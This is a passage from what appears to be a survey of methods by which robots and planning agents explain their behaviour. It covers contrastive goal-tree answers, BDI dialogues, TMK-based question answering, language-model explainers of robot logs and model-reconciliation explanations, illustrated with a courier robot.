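| E3 | valuings only | middle |
| E4 | beliefs only | bottom |
| E5 | beliefs and desires | bottom |

Winikoff and Sidorenko also estimated how much each ingredient changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. Including valuings raised the odds by 1,002%, making them about eleven times as high. Beliefs raised them by 127% and desires by 72%, while links lowered them by 69%.

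The estimate for valuings is the most trustworthy of these because E2 and E4 differ only in valuings and ended up at opposite ends of the ranking. The estimate for links is much weaker because only E1 contained a link, and E1 was also the longest explanation, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Winikoff and Sidorenko note this and do not recommend leaving links out.

Valuings may appeal to people partly because they contrast the chosen action with alternatives. People learned from SAM's valuing that the bus was faster than walking, which was one of the things they had expected to do. In the coffee survey, too, the valuing that included the alternatives did better than the one that didn't. But including an alternative isn't enough. SAM's beliefs-only explanation included the fact that no bicycle was available, and it still ranked last. Only the valuing gave a reason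 for choosing the bus over walking.

*The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) compared explanations that give both a goal and a belief with explanations that give only one, which none of the studies above did on a large scale. The 468 participants, all in the UK, each read descriptions of 28 actions by a domestic robot and rated one explanation for each action from 1 to 7. Seven of the explanations gave a belief, seven a goal, seven both, and seven only restated the action. The median total, out of 49, was 42 for both together, 38 for beliefs, 36 for goals and 20 for restating the action. The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant.

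This result seems to conflict with the contrastive method, which drops any goal that X and F share, but the two may be compatible. Kopecka and colleagues' participants answered "why did the robot do that?", with no alternative named, about a robot they had never encountered, and they may not have known its goal. Someone who asks the courier "why the ramp instead of the lift?" already knows that it is delivering a parcel. A system could still include the goal when answering newcomers.

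All four studies measured which explanations people liked, not what people learned from them. In Winikoff's trial, people preferred contrastive answers in some scenarios and full answers in others.

### Tracing a disagreement through dialogue

An answer often leads to another question, as when a user who hears that the parcel was not lift-safe asks how the robot knew. Koeman and colleagues' system supports such follow-up questions by recording the key events of a run and linking each one to the earlier events that led to it. When a user asks why the robot lifted some rubble, the system gives the plan the robot selected and the beliefs that made the plan usable. The user can click on a belief to see where it came from, and can keep tracing back to the start of the run.

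*Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) also uses the person's own account of events. The person and the agent each have a trace, which here records the agent's actions, beliefs and perceptions, and the plan it selected at each moment. The agent's trace is correct, while the person's is what they think happened or should have happened. In the dialogue, each side reveals parts of its trace until they find where the two traces differ.

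Dennis and Oren define the method for a small BDI language in which a program is a list of plans in order of priority. Each plan has a guard, the set of beliefs that must hold before the agent can select it. The dialogue works as follows:

1. The person asks why the agent did an action at a certain time, or why it did not. If the question is why it did not, the agent can ask in return why the person expected it.
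2. Whoever has to justify the action names the plan that would have produced it.
3. The other side can accept that plan, reply that it has no such plan, name a different plan that it thinks the agent selected, or ask why the agent would have selected the plan. If each side has named a plan, one of them can claim that its plan has priority.
4. A question about why the agent selected a plan leads to the beliefs in the plan's guard and the period over which each one held. The other side can accept each belief or deny it.
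5. A question about a belief leads either to something the agent perceived, where the dialogue stops, or to an earlier plan that changed the belief, which the two sides can discuss in the same way.

In one example, a rover stops at a waypoint instead of driving on to take a sample. The person asks why it did not make its second move at time 17. The rover asks why it should have, and the person names the plan for that move and its three guard beliefs. They agree that the rover was at the waypoint and had the goal of moving on. The person thinks the terrain was safe from time 6 until at least time 16, but the rover perceived at time 15 that it was no longer safe, which explains why it did not move.

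The other example concerns a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. The person expected it to inspect a wall, but it inspected the barrels. Both plans were usable, and the person and the robot both knew about them. The dialogue shows that the person had given the wall priority, while the robot's program put the barrels first.

Dennis and Oren prove that every dialogue ends, because questions about plans and beliefs lead to ever earlier moments in a run, and a run has a first moment. The number of moves grows at most in proportion to the number of plans, the number of beliefs in a guard and the length of the run. They also prove that if the two sides disagree about an action, some dialogue will reach the cause, which is a plan that one side lacks, a difference in priorities or a difference in what the agent perceived. Participants can find it by never accepting a claim that conflicts with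 their own trace and always asking why.

The dialogue can distinguish misunderstandings that would get the same response from a method that gives a single answer. Suppose two people ask a BDI version of the courier why it did not take the lift. One knows that parcels must be lift-safe but thinks this one is dry. The other has never heard of the rule. The contrastive method gives both the same factors. A dialogue with the first person ends at what the robot perceived about the parcel. With the second, it can end when the robot replies that it has no plan for taking the lift that applies to every parcel. The second person will keep making bad predictions about liquid parcels until she learns the rule, whereas the first was wrong only about this one.

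The proofs assume more of people than is realistic. Both participants must apply the rules of the BDI language correctly, so the person can hold wrong beliefs about the robot but can't reason badly or forget anything. She must also be able to state the plan she had in mind and how long she thinks each belief held. Each dialogue is guaranteed to find one disagreement but may miss others, and she then has to correct her trace and start again. Dennis and Oren ran their examples with a second program playing the human, so we don't yet know whether people could manage such a conversation.

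### Where these explanations can go wrong

An answer about the wrong foil can leave out the reason the person wanted. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula when the first side is ready. The contrastive answer was that it had a spatula. That would make sense to someone who expected the robot to toss the pancake, but not to someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake then. The filter had removed the fact that the first side was ready, and people preferred the full answer. Winikoff suggests having users state the foil themselves.

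Even a foil that the user states may not be in the tree. A user might have expected the courier to wait at the dock for a sealing kit, but the tree above has no action for waiting. The method can compare the ramp only with options that a programmer included. To answer this user, it would have to report that waiting was never an option, and it doesn't compute answers of that kind.

The labels in the tree can also mislead. Koeman and colleagues translate a program's terms into English using a dictionary handwritten for each application. For a drone that inspects oil rigs, they wrote the dictionary with guidance from the drone's developers. The developers confirmed that the resulting explanations would be useful to the drone's operators, but the operators did not test them. People who know what a term does in the program can easily miss that it suggests something different to others. For example,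 any source of heat could set off R5's Detect Human drive.

Winikoff's materials appear to contain an error of this kind. In two scenarios, a search-and-rescue drone has accepted a request to deliver supplies, but the full explanation describes its task as guiding the first responder. Software selected the factors from a tree and a person put them into English, so the error could be in the tree's label or in the person's wording. A reader who sees only the explanation can't tell which, and might conclude that the drone had misunderstood the request.

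The method also needs a goal tree, and the original courier has no library of plans to build one from, because it plans each trip from its table of actions. Its maker could write a tree just to explain the robot's actions, but the tree might not match how the robot chooses them. User ratings would not expose a mismatch, because a tree can produce explanations that people like even if no robot uses it. Kopecka and colleagues wrote the goal tree for their study themselves, and participants rated its explanations highly without ever seeing a robot act. If an agent's policy is a neural network, researchers can attribute goals and intentions to it based on its recorded behaviour, but these would be the researchers' hypotheses, not parts of the agent's program.

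## Answering questions from a description of how the agent was built

Newcomers often ask how an agent works in general before they have any particular action to ask about, as Krarup and colleagues report of the drilling planner's first users. A goal-plan tree is of limited use to them because it explains single actions. One alternative is to give the agent a machine-readable description of its own design and a program that finds answers in it.

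### Tasks, methods and knowledge

Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology write such descriptions as Task-Method-Knowledge (TMK) models. *Explanation as Question Answering based on a Task Model* (Goel, Sikka and colleagues, 2022) describes the three parts as the why, how and what of an agent. A TMK model of the courier robot might contain the following.

| Part | What it records | For the courier |
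|---|---|---|
| Task | a goal, what the agent needs to start, and what it produces | deliver a parcel: needs a parcel at the dock, produces a parcel at the office |
| Method | how the agent accomplishes the task | find the cheapest valid plan, then carry it out one action at a time |
| Knowledge | the information the agent works on | the five actions with their costs, preconditions and effects; "lift-safe" means dry or sealed |

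A method splits its task into smaller tasks, which have methods of their own. The agent can complete each of the lowest-level tasks with one action, one piece of knowledge or one exchange with the user.

The courier could answer "what does lift-safe mean?" from the knowledge part and "what do you need before you can deliver?" from the task. It could answer "how do you choose a route?" from the method, but not from the table of actions alone.

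### Looking up an answer in AskJill

Goel and colleagues built a question-answering program called AskJill into Skillsync, a system that matches companies wanting to retrain their staff with college courses. A company submits a training request, a college replies with a proposal, and Skillsync gives the proposal an alignment score.

Suppose a user types "What is an alignment score?" AskJill handles the question in four steps:

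1. A classifier trained by machine learning decides what kind of question it is, in this case one about vocabulary.
2. A second classifier, which follows written rules, picks out the term "alignment score" and turns the question into a database query.
3. The database returns the stored definition, that the score represents how well a training plan covers the objectives the company asked for.
4. If its confidence is above a set threshold, AskJill phrases the definition as a conversational reply and asks whether it helped.

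A college now knows what a high score means, but not how Skillsync calculates it or why the college's own proposal scored badly. The tested version of AskJill contained 41 terms and 10 tasks but no methods, so it could not explain the calculation. To explain a particular score, AskJill would also need a record of how Skillsync arrived at that score, which Goel and colleagues suggest adding.

They had collected 52 questions from 15 people, mostly future users, in five focus groups. Only 18 were about vocabulary or tasks, the two categories AskJill covered. Ten were about how Skillsync accomplishes a task. These counts are only a rough guide to what people want to know about an agent, because the facilitator had asked for questions about using the interface, and many of the questions were requests for instructions, such as how to add a competency.

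AskJill correctly answered all 1,511 questions in its training set, which is weak evidence that it can handle new ones. In a 2021 trial, seven users asked it 219 questions, and it answered 200 (91%) correctly. Of the 19 it missed, 10 were outside its scope, 8 used terms that the developers had removed from Skillsync's interface, and 1 contained a major language error. The sample is small, and only 106 of the questions were distinct. The trial did not measure whether users understood Skillsync better afterwards.

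### Letting a language model write the answer in VERA

AskJill can only return text that somebody has stored. In *Combining Cognitive and Generative AI for Self-explanation in Interactive AI Agents*, Sushri, Dass and colleagues (2024) kept the TMK model but had a language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, write the answers. Their system explains VERA, a learning environment in which students build models of ecosystems and simulate them. VERA's core developers wrote its TMK model by hand from the software documentation. This model does include methods, represented as states and the transitions between them.

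The published example follows the question "How can I best utilise the output of the system in VERA?"

1. The language model assigns the question to one of three classes. For a question about how VERA does something, the system loads the tasks and methods. A second class is for questions it can't answer. The example falls into the third, general class, for which the system loads all three parts of the TMK model.
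2. A similarity search picks the four entries closest to the question. Here they describe the explanation module itself, the ecology model, the "what if" experiment and the user.
3. The language model receives these entries, drafts an answer and refines it. The final version suggests analysing the simulation results, changing parameters and predicting the effects of future changes.

The second step looks fragile because the four similarity scores ranged only from 63% to 65%, and the top entry, on the explanation module, has little to do with using a simulation's output.

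To evaluate the system, its developer asked it 66 questions, most of them adapted from published lists of what people ask AI systems. The developer rated each answer high, medium or low on whether it included the relevant information, kept to the question and was factually correct. Every rating was high except one medium, given to an answer that did not keep closely enough to the question. A second researcher reviewed some of the ratings.

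The near-perfect marks are weak evidence because they came from the person who built the system. Sushri and colleagues acknowledge that this person's familiarity with it may have influenced both the questions and the ratings. One answer that received top marks was to the question "Why did my simulation give this particular output?" The system's only input is the question, so the answer must have been about simulations in general. A student trying to understand a puzzling result might have rated it lower.

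The test also didn't compare the system with a language model that had no TMK model. *Enhanced Question-Answering for Skill-based learning using Knowledge-based AI and Generative AI* (Dass, Madhusudhana and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that comparison. It describes Ivy, an agent that uses TMK models to explain skills taught in online courses. In an initial evaluation, Ivy's answers were deeper than those of an agent that had only unstructured text.

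### The same run at three levels of detail

AskJill and VERA describe an agent in general terms. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to explain what an agent did in a particular run, at a level of detail the reader chooses. The explanations come entirely from the agent's logs, combined with knowledge of what the logged events mean at each level. A BDI version of the courier might produce these accounts of one detour.

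| Level | Intended for | Account of the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | developers | goal reach_office created; third plan selected; action take_ramp finished |
| Design | designers | new goal to reach the office; new intention to use the ramp; took the ramp |
| Domain | users and experts in the field | took an unsealed liquid by the ramp, as the delivery rules require |

Mapping functions turn events at one level into events at the level above. Each level also has an explanation function, which links an event to its cause. At the implementation level, this function returns the closest goal in the same intention, so a developer who asks about take_ramp gets the goal reach_office. At the design level, it returns the closest event that caused the one being explained. A designer who asks about the action first learns that it came from a new intention, and can then ask about the intention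 and learn that it came from a new goal.

The prototype covers only the first two levels. Yan and colleagues leave the domain level to future work. To build it, developers would have to add descriptions of what the system is for, such as use cases. The framework can therefore already help people debug an agent, but its benefit to ordinary users is still only proposed.

*AgentSpeaX Explain Actually* criticises this framework and similar ones for treating the step from log to explanation as an engineering matter, without a formal semantics. This is a fair criticism of the implementation level, where taking the closest goal as the cause is a convention. Dennis and Oren, by contrast, could prove that their dialogues can reach the cause of a disagreement, because they had defined exactly how the agent selects its plans.

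### Language models that read the design and the logs

TMK models and mapping functions take expert work to write. A language model can instead read what the developers already have, such as program files and logs, and answer questions in ordinary English. Recent tests on robots suggest that the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on the kind of question.

Language models are very good at looking up facts in a description of a system. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (Duits, El Moutaouakil and Malavolta, 2026) tested nine models on three systems built with ROS2, a widely used framework for robot software. A ROS2 system consists of programs called nodes, which communicate through named topics and services. The researchers started each system, automatically extracted a map of its nodes and their connections, and gave the models this map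 along with questions such as whether a certain node publishes to a certain topic.

Of the 11,070 answers, 300 were wrong, and 249 of those were about the largest system, which had 40 nodes. All but three of the errors were about whether one node could reach another, and most of these involved a topic that every node publishes to by default. In some cases the language model found this topic but did not count it as a connection because it was too general, so whether those answers are wrong depends partly on how a connection is defined.

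Explaining why something went wrong is harder. In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) set up 20 situations on a home-assistance robot, such as a blocked route or a person refusing to help, so that they knew the true cause each time. They compared three methods of explaining what happened, all using the small language model phi4. The first gave the model all the relevant logs and diagnostic data. The second, their own system HEXAR, had a separate explainer for each of the robot's five modules and chose one to answer. The third ran all five explainers and had the model merge their answers. Each method produced 180 explanations.

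| | One language model reads everything | All five explainers, merged | HEXAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 73% | 92% | 97% |
| Included a false statement | 28% | 32% | 7% |
| Gave the cause and nothing false | 66% | 67% | 93% |

Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and they rarely disagreed. The merged version's explanations identified the cause almost as often as HEXAR's but contained false statements more than four times as often. Information about parts of the robot unrelated to the problem seems to mislead the language model.

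*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) sets a harder test in simulation, with a robot that runs a memory game in which a player repeats sequences of symbols. A behaviour tree controls the robot, arranging its checks and actions in branches that it works through in order. The researchers changed one thing about the simulated player at the start, such as how frustrated he was, and asked why the robot then behaved differently. A correct explanation had to include what they had changed. The language models received the raw record of the run and a detailed written description of the tree and the game, which is close to having the source code.

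Phi4 named the changed factor in 6% of its explanations when asked for one reason and 20% when asked for several. For DeepSeek-R1, a larger model with 32 billion parameters, the figures were 45% and 53%. The researchers' method, which builds a model of causes and effects from the tree, succeeded in all 196 cases where the change had made a difference.

The comparison favours their method, which had direct access to the rules of the simulation and returned almost ten explanations on average. Any of these could count as a success, while a language model asked for one reason had only one chance. Both language models were also small by 2026 standards and had to do everything in one prompt, so 53% is unlikely to be the best they can do. But phi4 did far better on the home robot than in the memory game, which suggests that the type of question matters too. A log may record a failed action directly,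 whereas in the game the cause could lie many steps before the behaviour being explained.

### When the description no longer matches the program

Suppose the building replaces its lift with one that can carry liquids, and the courier robot's maker removes the lift-safe precondition from the program but forgets to update the TMK model. When someone asks the robot how it chooses a route, it still answers that unsealed liquids go by the ramp. The answer is clear and agrees with the TMK model, but it is wrong, and the user finds out only when the robot takes an open bucket into the lift.

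AskJill missed eight questions because they used old interface terms. This is a milder case of a program changing while people's questions about it stayed the same. The failures were easy to see because AskJill didn't give a correct answer, but an outdated entry that still produces a plausible answer is harder to notice.

People can also introduce errors while writing the description. VERA's developers based their TMK model on the documentation, so they could have carried over outdated passages, and they then converted the model to another format by hand. In the AskJill paper's table of example tasks, the text listed as the inputs of a training request is the goal of a training proposal. The mistake may be only in the table, but if the database contains the same text, AskJill will repeat it to anyone who asks about those inputs.

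If the description of an agent is incomplete, an explanation method can miss reasons for the agent's behaviour. The causal method for behaviour trees, for example, relies on lists of what each part of the tree reads and changes. Love, Andriella and Alenyà show that if a list omits something, the method may never find explanations that depend on it.

Developers can check a description by generating part of it again from the running program. After every update, they could extract a map like the one Duits and colleagues used and compare it with the stored description to find components that have appeared or disappeared. Such a map shows only what was running when it was made, and it doesn't show what the components are for.

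Another way to check the description is to predict the agent's behaviour from it and then run the agent. The maker of the courier robot could give it a dry parcel, an unsealed liquid and a sealed liquid, and check that each goes by the route the description implies. The unsealed liquid would reveal the change to the lift rule. Someone who can't read the program can still run this test, but it only catches mismatches in the conditions they think to try.

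### When the language model adds something

Some additions are easy to detect because they refer to things that don't exist. In the memory game, when asked for a single reason, phi4 cited at least one non-existent variable in 188 of 190 explanations, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 8 of 195. Some of the invented names were close to real ones, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", while others, such as "CompletionStatus", matched nothing in the game. A short program can check every name in an explanation against the list of real ones, and any values against the log.

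A false statement is harder to catch when the things it mentions are real. In one of the HEXAR tests, the robot failed to bring a coffee because it was plugged into its charger, which disables navigation. The merged explanation gave this cause but falsely added that the plan was also wrong because it skipped the kitchen. The kitchen and the plan were both real, so a check of names would not have caught the error. A reader would have had to check the plan itself.

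Telling the language model not to invent things is a weak safeguard. VERA's prompt includes instructions to use only the supplied files and to admit when it doesn't know. It also specifies an answer of one or two sentences, but the published answer has four, so the model doesn't always follow its instructions. HEXAR's results suggest that restricting what the model reads works better, although 7% of HEXAR's explanations still contained something false.

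A stricter approach lets the language model only reword text that another program has derived. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*. Their robot inspects parts together with a person and stores facts about each run, such as its cost and duration. An existing algorithm turns the facts comparing two runs into a long, awkward text, which the language model then rewrites. The new versions were shorter and easier to read, and an automatic measure of similarity indicated that they kept the meaning. But a score for a whole text might hardly change if "cheaper" became "more expensive", so it would be safer to check each statement against the stored facts. An explanation that passes this check will still be wrong if the stored facts are wrong.

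## Explaining a plan to someone who expected a different one

Most of the explanations described so far, including the contrastive answers from goal-plan trees, don't take into account what the particular person believes. Dennis and Oren's dialogue does, but only if the person can state her own plans and beliefs. An explainer that already has a model of the person's beliefs could instead identify which ones make the plan look wrong and correct them.

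Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues turned this idea into a method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017). It applies when a plan is the best one in the agent's model but not in the person's model of the agent. The explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that make the plan the best one there too.

### Two models of the courier

Take the user who expected the courier robot to use the lift. She knows that the parcel is liquid, so not lift-safe, and that there is no sealing kit at the dock. She also knows what each action costs. But her model lacks three facts:

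- **d1:** take-lift requires a lift-safe parcel.
- **d2:** seal makes a parcel lift-safe.
- **d3:** seal requires a sealing kit.

In her model, the lift takes any parcel, and the robot can always perform the action seal, but it changes nothing. (A real user might guess more from the names of the actions.) She therefore expects the plan load, take-lift, hand-over, at a cost of 4, but sees the robot take the ramp, at a cost of 7.

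Write *M_R* for the robot's model and *M_H* for the person's model of the robot. Let *C*(*π*, *M*) be the cost of plan *π* in model *M*, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let *C\**(*M*) be the cost of the cheapest plan in *M*. The robot's plan needs explaining when

*C*(*π*, *M_R*) = *C\**(*M_R*), but *C*(*π*, *M_H*) > *C\**(*M_H*)

For the courier, 7 = 7 in the robot's model but 7 > 4 in the user's. An explanation is a set of corrections *E* such that

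*C*(*π*, *M_H* + *E*) = *C\**(*M_H* + *E*)

The method treats each model as a set of short statements, such as "take-lift has the precondition lift-safe" or "take-ramp costs 5". A correction adds one statement to the person's model or deletes one from it, and must bring that model closer to the robot's. Corrections can also concern the initial state or the goal, as when the person wrongly thinks the parcel is dry.

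This definition comes from *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021). The 2017 paper used a looser definition, which counted any corrections that narrowed the gap between the plan's cost and the lowest cost. By that definition, telling the user d1 and d2 would explain the ramp, because the gap shrinks from 3 to 2, although she would still have a lower-cost plan in mind.

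### Completeness, conciseness and monotonicity

An explanation is complete if, after hearing it, the person has no plan in her model that is better than the agent's. It should also be concise, which the researchers measure by the number of corrections. It is monotonic if it stays complete no matter what other true corrections the person learns later. The user could know any combination of the three missing facts, so there are eight possible states of her knowledge, which lead to three different expectations.

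| Facts the user has learned | Cheapest plan in her model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| none, d2, d3, or d2 and d3 | load, take-lift, hand-over | 4 |
| d1 | load, take-ramp, hand-over | 7 |
| d1 and d2 | load, seal, take-lift, hand-over | 5 |
| d1 and d3, or all three | load, take-ramp, hand-over | 7 |

Telling her d1 is enough to justify the ramp. But if she later hears that sealing makes a parcel lift-safe (d2), the ramp will look wrong again, because as far as she knows, the robot could have sealed the parcel and taken the lift for 5. Telling her both d1 and d3 prevents this, because the plan then remains optimal whether or not she learns d2.

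Sreedharan and colleagues compare four types of explanation, which give different answers for the courier.

| Type | What it includes | For the courier | Complete | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | corrections about actions in the plan | nothing | no | no |
| Minimally complete | the fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | d1 | yes | no |
| Minimally monotonic | the fewest that keep it optimal whatever she learns next | d1, d3 | yes | yes |
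| Model patch | every correction | d1, d2, d3 | yes | yes |

The plan patch is empty because the user is right about load, take-ramp and hand-over. Her mistakes concern two actions that the robot did not take. Any method that explains only the steps of a plan will miss mistakes of this kind.

A minimally complete explanation isn't always part of a minimally monotonic one. In the paper's example, a mobile robot called the Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Its user knows neither requirement, and doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The minimally complete explanation for why the robot tucks its arm is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she then learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the plan is missing a step to lower it. The minimally monotonic explanation leaves out the tucked-arm requirement and gives the other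 two facts, that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

Several explanations can also be equally short. Sreedharan and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs in which people seemed to prefer corrections about the effects of actions, so the number of corrections isn't all that matters to a listener.

Justifying a plan is a narrower aim than helping someone predict the agent. Suppose someone leaves a sealing kit at the dock. The courier will now seal its liquid parcels and take the lift, for a total of 5. A user who has learned only d1, or d1 and d3, will still expect the ramp, because she doesn't know what sealing does. Even the monotonic explanation ensures only that learning more about the agent's model won't undermine the justification for the plan it explains. It leaves out d2, which she needs to predict the new plan.

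Sreedharan and colleagues accept such omissions as normal. Schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's, and doctors tell patients less than they tell other doctors. Leaving things out seems reasonable for a passer-by who will see one detour, but the full list of three is probably better for someone who works with the courier every day.

### Searching for the corrections

To find a minimally complete explanation, the method starts from the person's model and tries sets of corrections from smallest to largest. After each change it runs a planner to find an optimal plan in the corrected model, and it stops when the robot's plan is equally good. Among sets of equal size, it first tries corrections about actions in the robot's plan or in the plan that the person expects. For the courier it tries d1 first, because the user expects take-lift and neither plan includes seal, and this correction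 is enough to end the search.

The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts from the robot's model and tests which facts can safely be left out. Without d1 the user expects the lift for 4, and without d3 she expects free sealing and a cost of 5. Without d2 the ramp is still optimal. If leaving out a fact breaks the explanation, the search does not need to test any larger set of omissions that includes that fact. It therefore examines only four of the eight models to find that d2 is the only fact that can be left out.

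The number of possible sets of differences doubles with each additional difference between the models. Sreedharan and colleagues timed the search for minimally complete explanations on four block-stacking puzzles. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

Explanations need a larger share of the full list of corrections in some tasks than in others. One or two corrections out of ten were enough in four problems about planetary rovers, while four logistics problems needed four or five out of five. A search designed to be faster replaces the test for the cheapest plan with simpler checks. It saved almost no time on the blocks and rovers problems, and in two logistics problems it returned three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

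No people took part in these tests. The researchers simulated each person's model by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the agent's model. Real misunderstandings are probably less random, since the gaps in a person's knowledge tend to be related. A user who has never seen the courier seal a parcel is likely to lack both d2 and d3.

### Two studies with search-and-rescue maps

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018). In their scenario, a robot inside a damaged building works with a human commander outside. Both start with the same floor plan, but collapsed walls have opened some routes and rubble has blocked others, so the robot's map gradually diverges from the commander's.

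In the first study, participants played the robot. They saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to their teammate's outdated map. They marked changes on the outdated map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and the best available. Each person explained 12 plans. Twelve people got only these instructions, and another ten were also asked to use as little information as possible.

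Most explanations from the first group listed every difference between the maps. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant differences without being told to. Most explanations from the second group were minimally complete. People can therefore give such explanations when asked, but the study gives little reason to think they prefer them. The maps contained few differences and there was no time limit, so listing everything was easy.

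The study is weaker evidence on whether people naturally explain a plan by correcting someone's model, because participants were asked to mark corrections on a map, and the researchers acknowledge that this primed them. Most participants thought the map changes were necessary but were less confident that the changes were sufficient. Some added notes comparing the plan's cost with that of an alternative. Others left out corrections that the teammate could work out by watching the robot. For example, a teammate who has seen the robot drive down a corridor knows that the corridor isn't blocked.

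In the second study, 27 people played the commander in a game with 12 maps. They saw the robot's plan on their own outdated map and had to judge whether it was the best plan or merely one that would work. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. They could skip a map without losing points. The researchers also warned them of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans were impossible. When a participant asked about a plan that was optimal for the robot, the game showed a minimally complete explanation, a plan patch or a model patch, chosen at random.

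The great majority of people who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the explanations worked, because the right answer after a complete explanation was always that the plan was optimal, and someone who assumed this every time would have scored well. The four or five maps where the plan patch could not prove the plan optimal are the best test, and Chakraborti and colleagues report that people chose correctly there too. But with 27 participants, three types of explanation and some people never asking for one, only about five people per map can have seen a plan patch.

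The study also recorded when people asked for an explanation. In theory, they should ask exactly when the plan is not optimal on their own map. But they did not ask in about 40% of those cases, and they did ask in about a third of the cases where the plan was optimal on their map. The method assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as reliably as the planner can, but they often seem unable to, even with a simple map in front of them. Some cautious players may also have asked when they had no real doubt, because they would be penalized for a wrong answer.

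### When the robot is unsure what the person believes

The most demanding assumption is that the explainer has an accurate copy of the person's model. In practice, *M_H* is the agent's estimate of that model. A rescue team's shared floor plan is a good starting point for the estimate, and the courier's maker might start from the leaflet it gives new users. But some people never read the leaflet, and others learn things that aren't in it.

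Sreedharan and colleagues deal with this by marking some statements in the person's model as uncertain and giving each a probability. An explanation's robustness is the total probability of the models in which it works. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the courier's user already knows d2. Telling her only d1 then has a robustness of 0.7, while telling her d1 and d3 has a robustness of 1 because it works whether or not she knows d2. Sreedharan and colleagues call the second a conformant explanation.

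The method needs to check only two of the possible models, however many statements are uncertain. The most permissive model includes every uncertain helpful effect and no uncertain preconditions, and the other model is the most restrictive. If the plan is optimal in the permissive model and can be carried out in the restrictive one, it is optimal in all the models between them. In one test with 16 possible models, this took 292 seconds, while finding an explanation for each model separately took 936. The same calculation can produce one explanation for several people with different misunderstandings, such as everyone in an office.

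A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. The system can instead ask the user what she knows. If she says she didn't know what sealing does, d1 is enough; if she did know, she also needs d3. Asking keeps the explanation short, but it lets the system say less because of a gap in her knowledge. Sreedharan and colleagues admit that this could count as lying by omission.

All of this works only if the user's actual model of the robot is among the possibilities listed. If she thinks the robot avoids the lift because it is afraid of getting stuck, and nobody has listed that belief, the method may correct her on points she wasn't wondering about.

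### Planning again with the person's alternative

When a person says what she expected, the explainer has a foil, an alternative to compare with the plan, and has less need to estimate her other beliefs. The planner can add her suggestion to its model as a restriction, plan again, and compare the two results. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025), a thesis on systems that combine discrete actions with continuously changing quantities such as a car's speed, takes this approach. A person can ask the planner to ban an action, replace it with another, move it before or after a certain time, or limit how often it occurs. She then sees how the new plan differs from the original, for instance in duration or number of steps.

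Suppose the courier takes the lift with a dry parcel and someone asks why it did not use the ramp. The planner bans the take-lift action, finds the plan that uses the ramp, and reports that it has a cost of 7, compared with 4 for the lift plan. This fully answers the question for someone who wondered whether the ramp would do just as well.

Replanning works less well for the user with the liquid parcel. When the planner has to include take-lift, it finds no plan. She learns that taking the lift was impossible but not why, and her model still lacks d1. She also has to take the result on trust, because the planner used the robot's model and in hers the lift is still available. Replanning can show how much worse an alternative is, whereas model reconciliation can correct the belief that made it seem attractive. The participants who added cost comparisons to their map corrections combined the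 two methods.

A named foil can also make a reconciliation shorter or more durable. If the user asks only about the plan load, take-lift and hand-over, learning d1 permanently answers her question, because that plan can't work with an unsealed liquid, whatever else she learns. Learning d2 would give her a different plan to ask about.

Finding no plan is harder to interpret in the systems that Sarwar studies. No algorithm can decide for every such system whether a plan exists, so a planner that returns nothing may just have failed to find one. Sarwar uses a separate analysis to try to prove, within set bounds, that there is no plan. To explain why a task is impossible, the thesis also proposes breaking it up at waypoints, which are states that any solution would have to pass through, and checking whether each can be reached. For a courier that must use the lift, one waypoint would be having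 the parcel made lift-safe, which is impossible without a kit. Using waypoints partly addresses Fox and colleagues' problem of turning an exhaustive search into a short argument.

### Doing what the person expects

The robot could also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan that makes sense to the person already. Researchers call such a plan explicable. It must work in the robot's model, and its cost in the person's model should be as close as possible to the cheapest there:

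*C*(*π*, *M_H*) ≈ *C\**(*M_H*)

If a user wrongly believes that robots may not use the lift, the courier could follow the plan she expects and take dry parcels by the ramp, at 7 instead of 4, and she would have no questions. It can't do this for a user who expects it to take a liquid parcel by the lift, because that plan won't work.

Conforming to the plan a person expects can make the robot less efficient. On the search-and-rescue maps, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. Plans that fully matched the person's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plans. Conforming also leaves the person's mistakes uncorrected, so the robot has to keep using worse plans because of them.

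A plan can make sense without revealing what it is for. Legible planning chooses actions that help an observer tell the agent's goal from other possible goals. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), the planner imagines an observer who judges each goal *g* by how sensible the observed actions would be if *g* were the goal:

*R* = (cost of the cheapest plan for *g*) / (cost of the cheapest plan for *g* that includes the observed actions)

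The observer gives each goal a probability proportional to *e*^(*R*/*τ*), adjusted for how likely the goal was beforehand. The number *τ* sets how strongly the observer favours efficient behaviour. The most legible plan is the one that leads the observer to give the true goal the highest probability.
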